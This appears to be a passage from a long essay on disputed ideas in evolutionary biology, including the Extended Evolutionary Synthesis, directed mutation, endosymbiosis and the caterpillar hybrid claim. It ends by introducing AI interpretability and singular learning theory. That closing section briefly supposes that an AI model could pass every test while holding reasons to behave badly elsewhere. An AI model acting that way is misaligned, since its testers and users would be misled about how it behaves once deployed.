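The fourth version has the boldest claims and the weakest evidence. It starts from James Shapiro's work on bacterial genetics. Cells contain proteins that cut, copy, join and move DNA, and Shapiro calls their activity "natural genetic engineering". In his account, much new variation comes from cells restructuring their own genomes, often under stress, rather than from accidental copying errors. Shapiro describes these cells as cognitive and their actions as purposeful.

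The physiologist Denis Noble, in a 2021 defence of his own criticisms of the Modern Synthesis, lists four discoveries that Shapiro thinks have overturned evolutionary theory:

- Barbara McClintock found pieces of DNA that move around the genome and affect other genes.
- Biologists found DNA sequences that connect genes into control networks.
- They also found large amounts of repetitive DNA that mostly does not code for proteins, and Shapiro argues that its amount matches an organism's complexity better than the amount of coding DNA does.
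- The ENCODE project found that cells copy much of this non-coding DNA into RNA.

The first two are standard biology, and the third is doubtful, since an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person. The fourth is real, but a cell can copy DNA that has no useful function. None of the four shows that cells change their genomes for a purpose. A mobile piece of DNA can spread by copying itself, even if it harms the cell. By Bourrat and Barron's test, some of these pieces are candidates for having their own goals, so their movements need not serve the cell's goals.

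Noble wants biologists to restore purpose to their explanations, and he proposes a way to measure it. He reports that in the heart's pacemaker, the statistical association between a gene and the heart's rhythm can be as low as 15% when the gene's real causal contribution is 80%. Other processes compensate when the gene changes. Noble thinks this gap is one form of evidence for purpose, because it shows how well the organism protects its functions from genetic variation.

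The gap measures robustness, and it is a good warning against judging a gene's importance by association alone. If a hospital has a backup generator, a power cut will have little effect on its lights, even though the mains normally supply all of the electricity. The generator has a purpose only because an engineer gave it one. The effect would be the same size if the backup had arisen by accident, so its size is not evidence of purpose. In organisms, selection can explain why backups evolve.

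Reber and Miller attribute cognition to every cell. Reber argues that consciousness began with the first living cells. In Miller's "cognition-based evolution", cells interpret uncertain information, solve problems together and use their genomes as tools, while selection only filters the results. DiFrisco and Gawne object to the gradualist reasoning behind such accounts, which holds that human thought must have come from a smaller amount of thought in simpler ancestors. Birds evolved flight gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but this does not imply that those dinosaurs could fly a little.

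Ball's reply defends the second version but not this one, because Ball accepts that saying all organisms act on desires goes beyond the evidence. Shapiro's theory could in principle earn more support than Reber's or Miller's because it suggests a prediction that would distinguish it from rival explanations. If cells choose their genetic changes, useful changes should arise more often when a cell needs them, beyond what a general increase in mutation would produce. Biologists have tested a similar claim, called directed mutation. The place of mobile DNA and control networks in standard theory does not depend on such a test, because biologists accepted both without concluding that cells plan their own evolution.

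## The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis: several ideas offered as one new framework

Niche construction and plasticity-first evolution are parts of a larger proposal, the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis (EES). Its supporters keep genetics and natural selection, but they want biologists to treat development as a cause of evolution's direction. The EES combines four ideas. Most biologists accept each one in some form, but they disagree about whether the combination is a new framework.

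### Four ideas and the claim that joins them

The four ideas are phenotypic plasticity, niche construction and two others:

- Developmental bias means that bodies develop in ways that produce some forms more readily than others. One group of centipedes has more than 1,000 species, and every one has an odd number of leg-bearing segments.
- Inclusive inheritance covers what parents pass on besides DNA sequences. Examples include epigenetic marks (chemical changes that affect a gene's activity but not its sequence), a mother's microbes, and the nut-cracking that young chimpanzees learn from older ones.

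Biologists interpret the evidence on each of the four topics in two ways, and Kevin Laland thinks the unconventional interpretations fit together. In all four of these interpretations, something that standard theory treats as a result of evolution is also one of its causes. If that is right, selection and development both help determine the direction of evolution. Laland said in a 2018 lecture, *The extended synthesis*, that supporters had not chosen the four topics for being more important or more neglected than others.

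The cichlid fishes of the African lakes Malawi and Tanganyika are a good example. Those in Malawi are more closely related to each other than to those in Tanganyika, yet each lake has some species with fleshy lips, some with protruding foreheads and some with short, strong jaws. The usual explanation is that similar conditions favoured similar variants in each lake. Supporters of the EES think this requires too much coincidence. They suggest that cichlids develop some shapes more easily than others, so the same shapes were available to selection in both lakes. The two causes could have worked together, and how much each contributed cannot be judged from the resemblance alone.

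### The exchange in *Nature*

The movement's first meeting took place in Altenberg, Austria, in 2008. Five years later, in *More on how and why*, Laland and colleagues conceded that the groups calling for change still resembled "a disorganized protest movement" and had no clear statement of what an extended synthesis would assume. By then, Laland and two others had formed a working group to write one.

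Laland's *The “Does Evolutionary Theory Need a Rethink?” Debate* describes what happened next. The group sent its paper to *Nature* in January 2014. Two referees praised it, two were scathing, and the journal rejected it. The editor then offered the group 800 words in a debate. *Nature*'s staff wrote the text from material the group supplied, and a week before publication the group and the editors were still arguing over it. An editor warned that if they couldn't agree, the journal would print the opposing article alone. The group learned who its opponents were only when the exchange appeared, and Laland is sure that the opponents had not seen the final version of the article they were answering.

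*Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* came out that October. Laland and seven co-authors answered "yes, urgently", and Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues answered "no, all is well". The editors chose these phrases at the last minute, and both sides disliked them. Laland's group argued that standard theory is too simple an account, in which new variation comes from random mutation, inheritance occurs through DNA, and selection alone causes adaptation. They also said that models with extra forms of inheritance make different predictions and help explain puzzles such as how fast the house finch colonised North America.

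Wray's group agreed that all four phenomena are important and said they study them themselves, but objected to giving them special status. Biologists had already added kin selection and other major ideas to the theory without renaming it, and many researchers could name a different topic that deserved more attention. The group also thought some of the evidence was weak. They knew of no new trait with a purely epigenetic basis, and of few cases outside the laboratory in which a plastic trait had become fixed.

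They called the four phenomena "add-ons" to selection, drift, mutation, recombination and gene flow, because evolution can happen without them. This test is too strict, because a process can be optional and still be important enough for a textbook. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes, is on their own list, but a lineage that reproduces without it can still evolve.

The exchange made the EES famous, but neither side could reply to the other, and it produced no agreed question to test. Laland and four sceptics did produce one that same year, in a joint paper on niche construction.

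### Three predictions and what became of them

The group published its full statement in 2015 as *The extended evolutionary synthesis* (Laland, Uller and colleagues). The paper contrasts what the group saw as traditional expectations with its own predictions. A large research project then set out to test twelve of these contrasts, and *Putting the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis to the Test* (Chiu and Laland, 2021) summarised the results. Three of the twelve are especially useful for judging the framework.

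| Question | Traditional expectation | EES prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Which comes first in adaptation? | Genetic change | A change in the trait can come first |
| Why do isolated populations evolve the same traits? | Mainly because selection is similar | Developmental bias and similar selection act together |
| Are environments that organisms modify different from others? | Not systematically | Yes, they tend to suit the organisms that made them, or their descendants |

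On the first, Chiu and Laland cite two analyses of published data in which populations tended to diverge in the same direction as their ancestors' plastic responses. They conclude that evolution will commonly, but not always, stabilise traits that began as plastic ones, and cite one of the project's own lizard studies as an exception. Given the spadefoot toads, it is reasonable to accept that a trait can appear before the genetic change that stabilises it. The claim that this is common is much less secure, because evolution usually reverses plastic changes in gene activity, and a series of mutations could also make evolved traits resemble plastic ones.

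The second prediction did better. Paul Brakefield's team at Cambridge studied how butterflies develop the eyespots on their wings. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which paid for the project, the team used the range of spots that one species could produce to predict correctly which types its relatives have. The team also found that developmental bias limits how far the spots can evolve independently, and that some groups escaped this bias and evolved more varied patterns. So development clearly affected which wing patterns evolved, but here the bias acted mainly as a limit. Biologists already called such limits "constraints", but supporters of the EES had hoped to show that bias also helps adaptation.

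Nobody in the project seems to have tested the third prediction directly. Clark and colleagues measured selection in the wild, but not what evolved as a result or whether constructed environments suited the organisms that made them. Chiu and Laland nevertheless cite the study as evidence that such environments "elicit distinctive evolutionary responses".

The wording of the predictions is also a problem. In Chiu and Laland's list, five of the twelve say only that something can, may or sometimes does happen, so a single good example would confirm them. In *Science magazine’s piece on the Giant Templeton Evolution Grant, and my response* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne objected in advance that the real question was how often such things occur. Some of the traditional expectations are also stronger than what traditional biologists believe. One is that heritable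 variation is unbiased, but Wray's group had written that development can certainly influence the range of traits available to selection. An experiment could therefore refute the expectation of unbiased variation without refuting their theory.

### Why no single experiment could settle it

The philosopher Tim Lewens joined the project to clarify what the two sides disagreed about. In *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (2019), which the Templeton grant helped to fund, Lewens calls those who want deep revisions "radicals" and those who expect the theory to grow by addition "accretionists". They disagree about biological facts, the history of their field, and concepts such as "evolutionary process". Much of the disagreement depends on whether standard theory is a set of assumptions or a set of tools.

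The Price equation, which biologists have used since the 1970s, shows why this matters. It gives the change in a population's average trait, z, from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much an individual's offspring differ from it in the trait, on average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance, whether or not the trait passes through genes.

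In a hypothetical field, half the plants carry an epigenetic mark. Marked plants leave three offspring each, and unmarked plants leave two. If z is 1 for a marked plant and 0 for an unmarked one, the covariance is 0.25 and w̄ is 2.5, so selection alone would raise the marked share by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. If a fifth of the marked plants' offspring lose the mark, the second term is −0.3 / 2.5, or −0.12, and the share instead falls to 48%.

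A radical can say that epigenetic inheritance reversed the outcome, so a theory that assumes inheritance through DNA is wrong, while an accretionist can say that a standard equation gave the answer. Both are right, and better measurements of the plants would not change either's mind. Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day used the same equation in a book on the evolutionary importance of non-genetic inheritance, and remained sceptical of the EES. When Lewens wrote, Brakefield, whose butterfly research is among the best evidence for the EES, had not endorsed its more radical claims either.

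The two sides also answer different questions about adaptation. Accretionists emphasise questions such as why peppered moths in the woods of Derbyshire became dark, which happened because selection favoured dark moths over pale ones. Radicals emphasise questions such as why the moths evolved camouflage and not a chemical spray to drive off birds, probably because a moth's development can produce a new colour far more easily than a spray. The two answers are compatible.

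Some of the dispute is still factual. An animal can learn by trial and error to escape a predator that its species has never met, and then pass the skill to its young. Radicals think other developmental processes explore possibilities in a similar way and often produce useful traits that selection never favoured before. Accretionists seem willing to accept this only for learning. Experiments could settle this disagreement, which is only one part of the larger dispute.

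Lewens concludes that complete victory for the EES will be hard to achieve because people would have to accept many separate claims. If five independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. Supporters also disagree about how much they want to change. Laland presents the EES as an alternative that biologists can use alongside the standard approach, whereas Müller wants a comprehensive new synthesis.

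### The grant and the Royal Society meeting

The Templeton Foundation announced its support in 2016. The University of St Andrews, which led the project, put the grant at £5.7 million, with another £2 million from the participating institutions (*International project to further our understanding of evolution*, 2016). In dollars, *Science* magazine reported $8.7 million, while Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller give $7.5 million in *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (2025). The money supported 22 studies at eight institutions.

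Coyne called this "agenda-driven science". According to *Science*, the foundation approached Laland after reading the *Nature* exchange. Coyne argued that a body not run by scientists had chosen which theory to promote, and that the recipients were setting out to demonstrate a particular conclusion. He also argued that other researchers would move towards the funded topics because their careers depend on grants. He estimated that the grant might equal 10% of what the US National Science Foundation spends on evolutionary biology. Spread over three years, it was closer to 5%, which is still a lot for one framework.

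The main reply came from the philosopher Alan Love, who said the money allowed a much larger project than would otherwise have been possible. A reader of Coyne's blog added that the money had not been taken from better research, since Templeton would have spent it on its own interests anyway. Supporters of the EES also told Veigl and colleagues that the rise of molecular biology had made work in fields such as ecology and developmental biology harder to fund. This makes it plausible that no other funder would have paid for the tests, but it does not show that other funders had refused.

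The individual studies don't look like the products of a weak programme. The project led to more than 200 papers, some in leading journals, and the work on butterflies and beetles would be valuable under any theory. Criticism of the framework is more convincing. A Templeton executive had described the grant as an opportunity "to show there is something there or to move on to other things". Chiu and Laland's summary doesn't count any of the twelve predictions as a failure, and Laland told the John Templeton Foundation that the project was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the research the ideas would need. The foundation later gave a second, much smaller grant for bringing the EES into classrooms, which is harder to defend than funding tests of the framework because its central claims are still in dispute.

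The Royal Society and the British Academy held a joint meeting on the subject in 2016. Opponents protested in a letter to the Royal Society that reportedly compared the event to letting advocates of homeopathy organise a meeting. The organisers struggled to get prominent defenders of standard theory to attend. Veigl and colleagues argue that such comparisons, and the charge of "post-truth" thinking, dismiss a whole movement without answering its individual claims. They also found supporters describing their critics as dogmatic and as people who "police the neighborhood". They formally interviewed 14 supporters and no opponents, so the interviews are a better guide to how the movement sees itself than to why its critics objected.

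The foundation has since taken an interest in agency as well. In 2023 it published Ball's survey *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, and in *The John Templeton Foundation is at it again* (2024) Coyne described a three-year, $14.5 million grant that had ended that August. Coyne thinks "agency" and "purpose" are new names for the foundation's old aim of showing that science points to God. If so, Ball's survey did little for that aim, because Ball looks for explanations of agency that need nothing beyond physics.

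### The parts and the whole in 2026

Researchers still discuss the EES. The 2015 paper has nearly 1,000 citations in Scopus, though many may come from critics. *Evolving a Field*, a critical article, reports that the framework has recently gained considerable support among researchers who study human evolution and has developed its own branch in that field. Another 2026 review, *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, still treats it as an open question whether the evidence justifies calling the EES a new paradigm.

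The ideas included in the framework have also changed. That review adds symbiosis, and the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, includes agency as a central concept. A framework that gains new ideas this easily becomes harder to test, because evidence against one idea need not count against the others.

The individual ideas in the EES have fared better than the framework that combines them. Biologists study plasticity, developmental bias and niche construction with or without the new name, and they accept that some organisms inherit more than DNA, although the importance of this for evolution is still disputed. Evolutionary biology has therefore absorbed most of the EES. Lewens describes a more modest kind of success that may already be happening, in which a medium-sized community of researchers uses the framework to produce work that everyone values. For the framework to add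 something beyond its separate ideas, these researchers would need to make discoveries by connecting them.

Dung beetles may be the best place to study inheritance, niche construction and plasticity together, and somebody studying only one of these could miss how they interact. A mother beetle lays an egg in a ball of dung and leaves some of her microbes with it, and the larva then reworks the ball from inside. When researchers in Armin Moczek's laboratory at Indiana University prevented this reworking, larvae of two species grew into smaller adults, while a third species was unaffected. But the experiment was about how beetles grow, and as Laland said of extra forms of inheritance, "You have to show they actually affect how evolution works." Showing this in beetles would mean following populations with and without the reworking over many generations to see whether they evolve differently.

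## Endosymbiosis, directed mutation and larval transfer: challenges that evidence settled

Much of the dispute over the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis remains open because few experiments could count against the framework as a whole. Three other challenges in biology had clearer results. Biologists now accept that mitochondria and chloroplasts descend from free-living bacteria. They confirmed that starving bacteria keep producing useful mutations, but rejected the idea that the bacteria direct them. They also refuted a claim that caterpillars came from a cross between insects and velvet worms. Lynn Margulis, who was right about mitochondria, helped publish the claim about caterpillars, so her career is a good test of how much an earlier success should count in favour of a later idea.

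### Organelles that were once bacteria

Plant, animal and fungal cells are eukaryotic, which means they keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. They also contain organelles, small structures with particular jobs. Mitochondria use oxygen to release energy from food, and chloroplasts carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. The biologist Ford Doolittle, interviewed by Gitschier in *The Philosophical Approach*, recalls the dominant account of how such cells arose. In that account, bacteria evolved into blue-green algae (now called cyanobacteria), these evolved into more complicated algae, and all other eukaryotes descended from those algae.

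Margulis, then called Lynn Sagan, argued instead in *On the origin of mitosing cells* (Sagan, 1967) that mitochondria and chloroplasts had once been free-living cells. Other cells took them in, and they survived as endosymbionts, organisms that live inside another organism. They gradually lost their independence and most of their genes. The Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkovsky had suggested the same origin for chloroplasts in the early twentieth century, but biologists had largely overlooked the idea. According to *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, the new idea in 1967 was that mitochondria and chloroplasts came from two separate endosymbionts, which a paper by Goksøyr also suggested.

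Gray (2017) repeats a report that more than a dozen journals rejected Margulis's paper before the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* published it. The paper's third proposal, about how cells came to swim and divide, has not held up. A referee in 1967 could reasonably have doubted parts of the paper, so the rejections don't necessarily show that editors were closed-minded.

The paper offered testable hypotheses about the origin of organelles, and *Beyond publishing primary research papers* credits Margulis with being the first to set out a series of them. If an organelle was once a bacterium, it may still have some DNA of its own. Biologists had already found DNA in the chloroplasts of the alga *Chlamydomonas*, and *Symbiosis is woman* calls this discovery critical support for Margulis's thinking. But the discovery did not rule out the rival account, because an organelle could also contain DNA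 if the cell had enclosed some of its own genes in a separate compartment.

If chloroplasts formed from the cell's own material, their genes should most resemble those in the nucleus of the same cell. If they were once cyanobacteria, their genes should more closely resemble those of living cyanobacteria, even though the chloroplast and the nucleus have shared a cell for over a billion years. Comparing the genes could therefore distinguish the two accounts, and in 1967 nobody knew what the comparison would show.

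Biologists could test endosymbiosis once the microbiologist Carl Woese developed a way to compare the RNA in ribosomes, which every cell uses to make proteins. Linda Bonen, Woese's technician, brought the method to Doolittle's laboratory in Halifax, Canada. The researchers fed radioactive phosphorus to a culture, extracted its RNA and cut it into fragments with enzymes. They then spread the fragments out in two dimensions and analysed each spot. If a chloroplast's RNA gave 100 fragments and shared 60 of them with a cyanobacterium but only 20 with the ribosomes that the alga's nucleus encodes, the chloroplast would be more closely related to the bacterium.

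Genetic comparisons in the mid-1970s clearly grouped chloroplasts with cyanobacteria. Mitochondria took longer to place because their genes had changed more, but by the mid-1980s the evidence pointed to the bacteria now called alphaproteobacteria. Biologists accepted the central claim of endosymbiosis and revised their account of how complex cells arose. They did not have to give up natural selection, which acts on a merged cell as it does on any other.

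### The spirochaete hypothesis

The third proposal concerned flagella, the whip-like tails that sperm and many single-celled eukaryotes use to swim. A eukaryotic flagellum contains nine pairs of fine tubes around a central two and grows from a structure called a basal body. Margulis suggested that flagella came from spirochaetes, corkscrew-shaped bacteria that swim well. A spirochaete attached to a larger cell would have helped it pursue food. Over many generations, the spirochaete's genes would also have produced the structures that separate chromosomes during mitosis, when a cell divides. The proposal was therefore meant to explain the "mitosing cells" of the paper's title.

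Biologists could test this hypothesis with the same kinds of evidence as before. In 1989 one team reported DNA in the basal bodies of *Chlamydomonas*, but later work placed the genes in the nucleus. A lack of DNA does not rule out a spirochaete origin, since mitochondria and chloroplasts have also lost most of their genes, many of them to the nucleus. But if spirochaete genes moved to the nucleus, some of the nuclear genes that build flagella should resemble those of spirochaetes, and no comparison has convincingly shown this. John Hall, a computational biologist in Margulis's department, wrote a paper arguing that spirochaete genes had contributed to the genomes of complex organisms. *Row at US journal widens* (Dolgin, 2009) reports that three anonymous reviewers accepted the paper, and that a member of the journal's editorial board then found fault with how Hall compared the sequences.

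*Prokaryotic symbiotic consortia and the origin of nucleated cells* describes Margulis's considerable efforts to defend a symbiotic origin for cell movement. They had little effect on most biologists. She made this proposal in the same paper as her successful one, and it was specific enough to test, but it failed because the evidence did not turn up.

### The Luria–Delbrück test

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück produced the best-known evidence that mutation is random with respect to need. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and put each one on a plate with a virus that kills bacteria. Most cells died, but a few were resistant and grew into colonies. Either contact with the virus had made those few cells resistant, or they had mutated by chance beforehand.

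Both explanations fit the average number of colonies, but they predict different variation between cultures. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small probability of becoming resistant, so the counts should differ only by chance, with a variance about equal to their mean. If mutations occur while the culture is growing, the count depends heavily on when they occur. A cell that mutates just before the test leaves one resistant cell, whereas a cell that mutates five divisions earlier leaves 2⁵ = 32. A few cultures should therefore have very high counts.

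These invented counts, from ten cultures in each case, show the difference:

| Explanation | Resistant colonies in each culture | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus causes resistance | 1, 3, 4, 2, 7, 5, 4, 6, 2, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mutations arise during growth | 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 32, 1, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 98 |

The variance is the sum of the squared differences between each count and the mean, divided by nine (one less than the number of cultures). Luria and Delbrück found variances far above the means, so at least most of the mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. As *What is mutation?* recounts, Joshua and Esther Lederberg later found much the same for resistance to many antibiotics.

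### Mutations in starving bacteria

The test left a gap because the virus killed sensitive bacteria too quickly for them to respond by producing the right mutation, even if they were able to. In 1988 John Cairns, Julie Overbaugh and Stephan Miller used starvation instead. They put *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Colonies that could digest it kept appearing afterward, at a rate that mutations from before the test did not seem to explain. The three suggested that bacteria might have some way of choosing which mutations to make.

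Decades earlier, the geneticist Carl Lindegren had made a similar claim, that yeast cells direct their mutations in response to changes in their surroundings. According to *Crossing paths and avoiding catastrophe*, biologists rejected this immediately because it sounded like Lamarckism, the inheritance of acquired traits. They took the claim about *E. coli* much more seriously. It concerned a well-understood gene, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment and look for the cause.

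Much of their work used a strain whose lactose gene has one extra letter of DNA. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an extra letter shifts every group after it, and losing a letter nearby can restore the correct grouping. Researchers also looked elsewhere in the genome for mutations that did nothing to help the cells use lactose. If mutation were directed, only the useful mutations should have become more common. Suppose a particular useful mutation and a particular useless one each normally occur in one cell in a billion. A general fifty-fold increase would produce 50 of each per billion cells, but directed mutation would produce 50 useful ones and still only one useless one.

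The researchers also found many useless mutations, and *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) concludes from this that the mutation is not directed. One explanation is that starvation raises the mutation rate through the cell's own stress responses. Cells turn on a set of genes for repairing damaged DNA, including one for an enzyme that copies DNA inaccurately. Some cells get the mutation they need by chance, while many others get useless or harmful ones.

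The rival explanation is gene amplification. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* reports that the faulty lactose gene still produces 1–2% of the normal amount of enzyme, and that some colonies carry 20 to 100 copies of the gene. If each copy contributes equally, these cells make between 20% and 200% of the normal amount, which can be enough to live on lactose. On this account, cells that happen to have extra copies start to grow, though slowly. Each new copy is another place where a correcting mutation can occur, so a correction becomes more likely even if the mutation rate per copy stays the same.

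Supporters of the two explanations disagreed about whether amplification leads to the correcting mutations or is a separate route to growth. But *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* points out that the explanations are conceptually very similar, because in both, mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Both therefore preserve the principle that Cairns and his co-authors had questioned.

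Biologists accepted the finding. Colonies do appear during starvation, and biologists can no longer assume that the mutation rate is constant. *What is mutation?* goes further and suggests that regulated mutation may be the rule, from bacteria to humans. It is harder to say whether cells evolved this response because the extra mutations help them, since the mutations might be an unavoidable side effect of DNA repair. Neither answer would support James Shapiro's broader claim that cells change their genomes for a purpose.

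### Caterpillars and velvet worms

Many animals start life as larvae that look nothing like the adults they become. Donald Williamson, a retired zoologist at the University of Liverpool, thought such larvae had originally been adults of a different lineage. He proposed that two distantly related animals had cross-bred, and that their descendants used one ancestor's genes as larvae and the other's as adults.

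Williamson had tried to show that such crosses were possible. In 1989 and 1990 he raised larvae that looked like young sea urchins from what he believed were sea-squirt eggs fertilised with sea-urchin sperm. The biologist Michael Hart tested DNA from the supposed hybrids and published the result in 1996. Mitochondria normally pass from mother to offspring in these animals, so real hybrids should have had sea-squirt mitochondrial DNA. The larvae had sea-urchin DNA instead, which suggests that they had grown from ordinary sea-urchin eggs.

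Hart (2008) complained in a letter to *American Scientist* that Williamson had misdescribed this as an unsuccessful search for sea-squirt DNA. Williamson replied that the result showed the hybrids had inherited their father's mitochondria, as some shellfish do. He also pointed out that two of the urchins had four-part bodies, which he said nobody had recorded before. Those bodies may deserve an explanation, but inheritance of mitochondria from the father would have needed separate evidence. Williamson had treated a result that counted against the hypothesis as a discovery about hybrids. The biologists Jonathan Allen and Margaret Pizer wrote that one of them had tried a similar cross in 2002 and failed, and that nobody had published a confirmation.

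In August 2009 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the boldest version of Williamson's larval transfer hypothesis online. *Caterpillars evolved from onychophorans by hybridogenesis* proposes that caterpillars came from velvet worms, soft-bodied animals with many stubby legs. Unlike many heterodox papers, it offers a clear test. If it is right, insects with caterpillars, grubs or maggots should have two recognisable sets of genes, one from velvet worms for building the larva and another from insects for building the adult, while animals without larvae should have only one.

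Hart and Richard Grosberg answered in the same journal about two months later, using data other scientists had already published. Scientific American's *Controversial caterpillar-evolution study formally rebutted* summarises their case. All the available gene comparisons provided strong evidence against the idea that these insects had acquired a package of velvet-worm genes. Williamson had also predicted that the insects would have larger genomes than velvet worms, but one velvet worm has a larger genome than almost any known insect.

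The gene comparison is stronger evidence than genome size, because genomes can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to hybridisation, and biologists then had a published size for only one velvet worm. Later measurements strengthened the size argument. Jeffery, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Genome size and chromosome number in velvet worms (Onychophora)*, found about 5 to 19 picograms of DNA in seven species. That is roughly 5 to 19 billion letters, compared with about 3 billion in a human genome.

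PNAS never withdrew the paper, and printed it that November in the same issue as the rebuttal. Williamson later made a similar argument in the journal *Symbiosis*, which retracted the article in 2011. The journal's editor, quoted by Why Evolution Is True, said that Williamson had done nothing wrong, but that much of the article repeated earlier work without sufficiently addressing previous concerns.

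### How the paper got into PNAS

Most papers submitted to PNAS went through ordinary peer review, but members of the academy could also "communicate" papers by non-members. Grant (2009), in *PNAS scraps special submission*, explains that a member could do this twice a year and had to obtain at least two reviews, from reviewers the member chose. The editorial board made the final decision, but the editor-in-chief, Randy Schekman, reported in a letter to members that it had rejected only 32 of about 800 communicated papers in a year, or 4%.

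Margulis communicated Williamson's paper. She told *Scientific American* that she had needed "6 or 7" reviews to get the "2 or 3" positive ones required. Schekman told Corbyn (2009, *Probe leaves butterfly paper's fate up in the air*) that members had to submit every review they received. Margulis denied any wrongdoing, but her accounts differed. She told Corbyn that four of the six reviews were strongly in favour. In a letter that Dolgin saw, she listed eight people: three had written formal reviews, three had declined, and two were amateur naturalists whose comments she had left out.

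One of the favourable reviewers, the palaeontologist Mark McMenamin, told Dolgin that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but that he was "willing to lower that bar" because evolutionary biologists were entrenched. Resistance to new ideas can be a good reason to publish an untested hypothesis, but not to overlook existing data, which don't depend on how open-minded the profession is. According to Inside Higher Ed, Schekman thought the paper would probably not have passed ordinary review.

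PNAS announced in September 2009 that it would end communicated submissions the following July. According to the journal's editorial on the change (2009), the academy's council had approved it in early August, after votes by the editorial board and a poll of members. Williamson's caterpillar paper appeared online on 28 August, after the council's approval, so the paper's critics did not cause the decision. The main reason given in the editorial was the popularity of direct submissions, which had risen from 31 in 1995 to 10,573 in 2008, while communicated papers declined. A spokesman for PNAS told Dolgin that Margulis's submissions had not driven the decision and called it "bad timing".

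There was also a case for keeping the communicated route. David Rand and Thomas Pfeiffer compared citations of more than 2,600 PNAS papers from 2004 and 2005. Grant reports in *PNAS review policy... by numbers* that communicated papers received about as many citations as direct submissions on average, but that the most-cited tenth of communicated papers were cited more than the most-cited tenth of direct submissions. The route may have helped some unusually influential work get published. But citations don't show that a paper is correct, and the study did not account for publicity from press releases.

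### When each claim could have failed

All three challenges implied results that their supporters would not want to see, but biologists obtained those results at different times.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | When biologists had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria and chloroplasts were bacteria (1967) | Their genes most resemble those in the cell's own nucleus | One to two decades later; it supported the claim |
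| Starving bacteria choose their mutations (1988) | Useless mutations also become more common | About a decade later; it contradicted the claim |
| Caterpillars came from velvet worms (2009) | Insects with caterpillars have no package of velvet-worm genes | Before the paper appeared; it contradicted the claim |

Naming a test is not enough, since Williamson did so more explicitly than many successful scientists do. He asked geneticists for a test whose answer was already in the literature, whereas in 1967 a biologist could not have looked up whether chloroplast genes resembled those of cyanobacteria. He had also explained away an earlier unfavourable result. Checking whether a proposed test has already been done takes a reviewer little effort and can save a good deal of work.

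Supporters of niche construction and plasticity-first evolution were much slower to state what would count against their frameworks, partly because their questions are harder to settle. One good set of comparisons can show whether chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria, but not how often plasticity comes first or how strongly organisms steer evolution. The slower progress of those debates is therefore weaker evidence against the frameworks than it may appear.

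### What Margulis's record was worth

Margulis had been right when many journals rejected her work, so it was reasonable to take her next unpopular idea more seriously than a stranger's. Suppose that one in 100 radical proposals is correct. Even if the figure rose to one in ten for advocates who had already been proved right in a similar dispute, which is a generous assumption, nine in ten of their proposals would still be wrong.

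Direct evidence can quickly outweigh such a record. A one-in-ten chance is odds of 1 to 9. The published gene comparisons would lower those odds to 1 to 9,000 if their results were 1,000 times more likely with Williamson wrong than with him right. Without Margulis's support, the odds would have fallen from 1 to 99 to 1 to 99,000. Her support makes the claim eleven times more likely, but there is no good reason to believe it in either case.

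Her record was also more mixed than the story of the rejected paper suggests. The 1967 paper was right about mitochondria and chloroplasts but apparently wrong about flagella. She later argued that new species form through mergers between unrelated organisms, which most biologists reject as a general account. Her success with organelles showed that she could recognise a neglected idea about cells, but it was less relevant to whether a moth could have inherited genes from a velvet worm. An editor in 2009 had good reason to read the larval transfer paper carefully, and that should have included searching for the data that Hart and Grosberg found.

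## Singular learning theory and the neuron dispute: challenges inside AI interpretability

Hart and Grosberg could rebut the claim about caterpillars within two months because other scientists had already published the genetic data. Researchers who study AI models are often even better placed to test claims, because they can copy the whole system, change any part of it, and rerun it as often as their budget allows.

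Interpretability is the study of what the parts of an AI model do and how they combine to produce an output. A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters automatically until the outputs are good, so developers can build a capable network without knowing how it reaches its answers. Many researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation, much as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. Alignment researchers want to understand the computation because a model may behave well in every test for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere.

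AI interpretability has recently faced two challenges to its basic concepts. Singular learning theory came from mathematical statistics, and some researchers argue that it can serve as a theoretical framework for neural networks in general. The dispute over single neurons began inside the field, when someone who had helped find the standard evidence decided it was wrong.

### A theory for models with redundant parameters

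The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory and set it out in a 2009 book. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters, rather than choosing one, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Neural networks violate the usual assumption in classical statistics that different settings produce different predictions. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5) all multiply it by 6. Watanabe called such models singular. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others at the research organisation Timaeus brought the theory into alignment research.

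The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set. Suppose training has produced a good solution, and consider the nearby settings whose loss (a measure of error) is at most slightly higher. Halving the permitted increase in loss shrinks the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of about 2^λ. This leaves about one thirty-second of the volume if λ = 5 and about a millionth if λ = 20.

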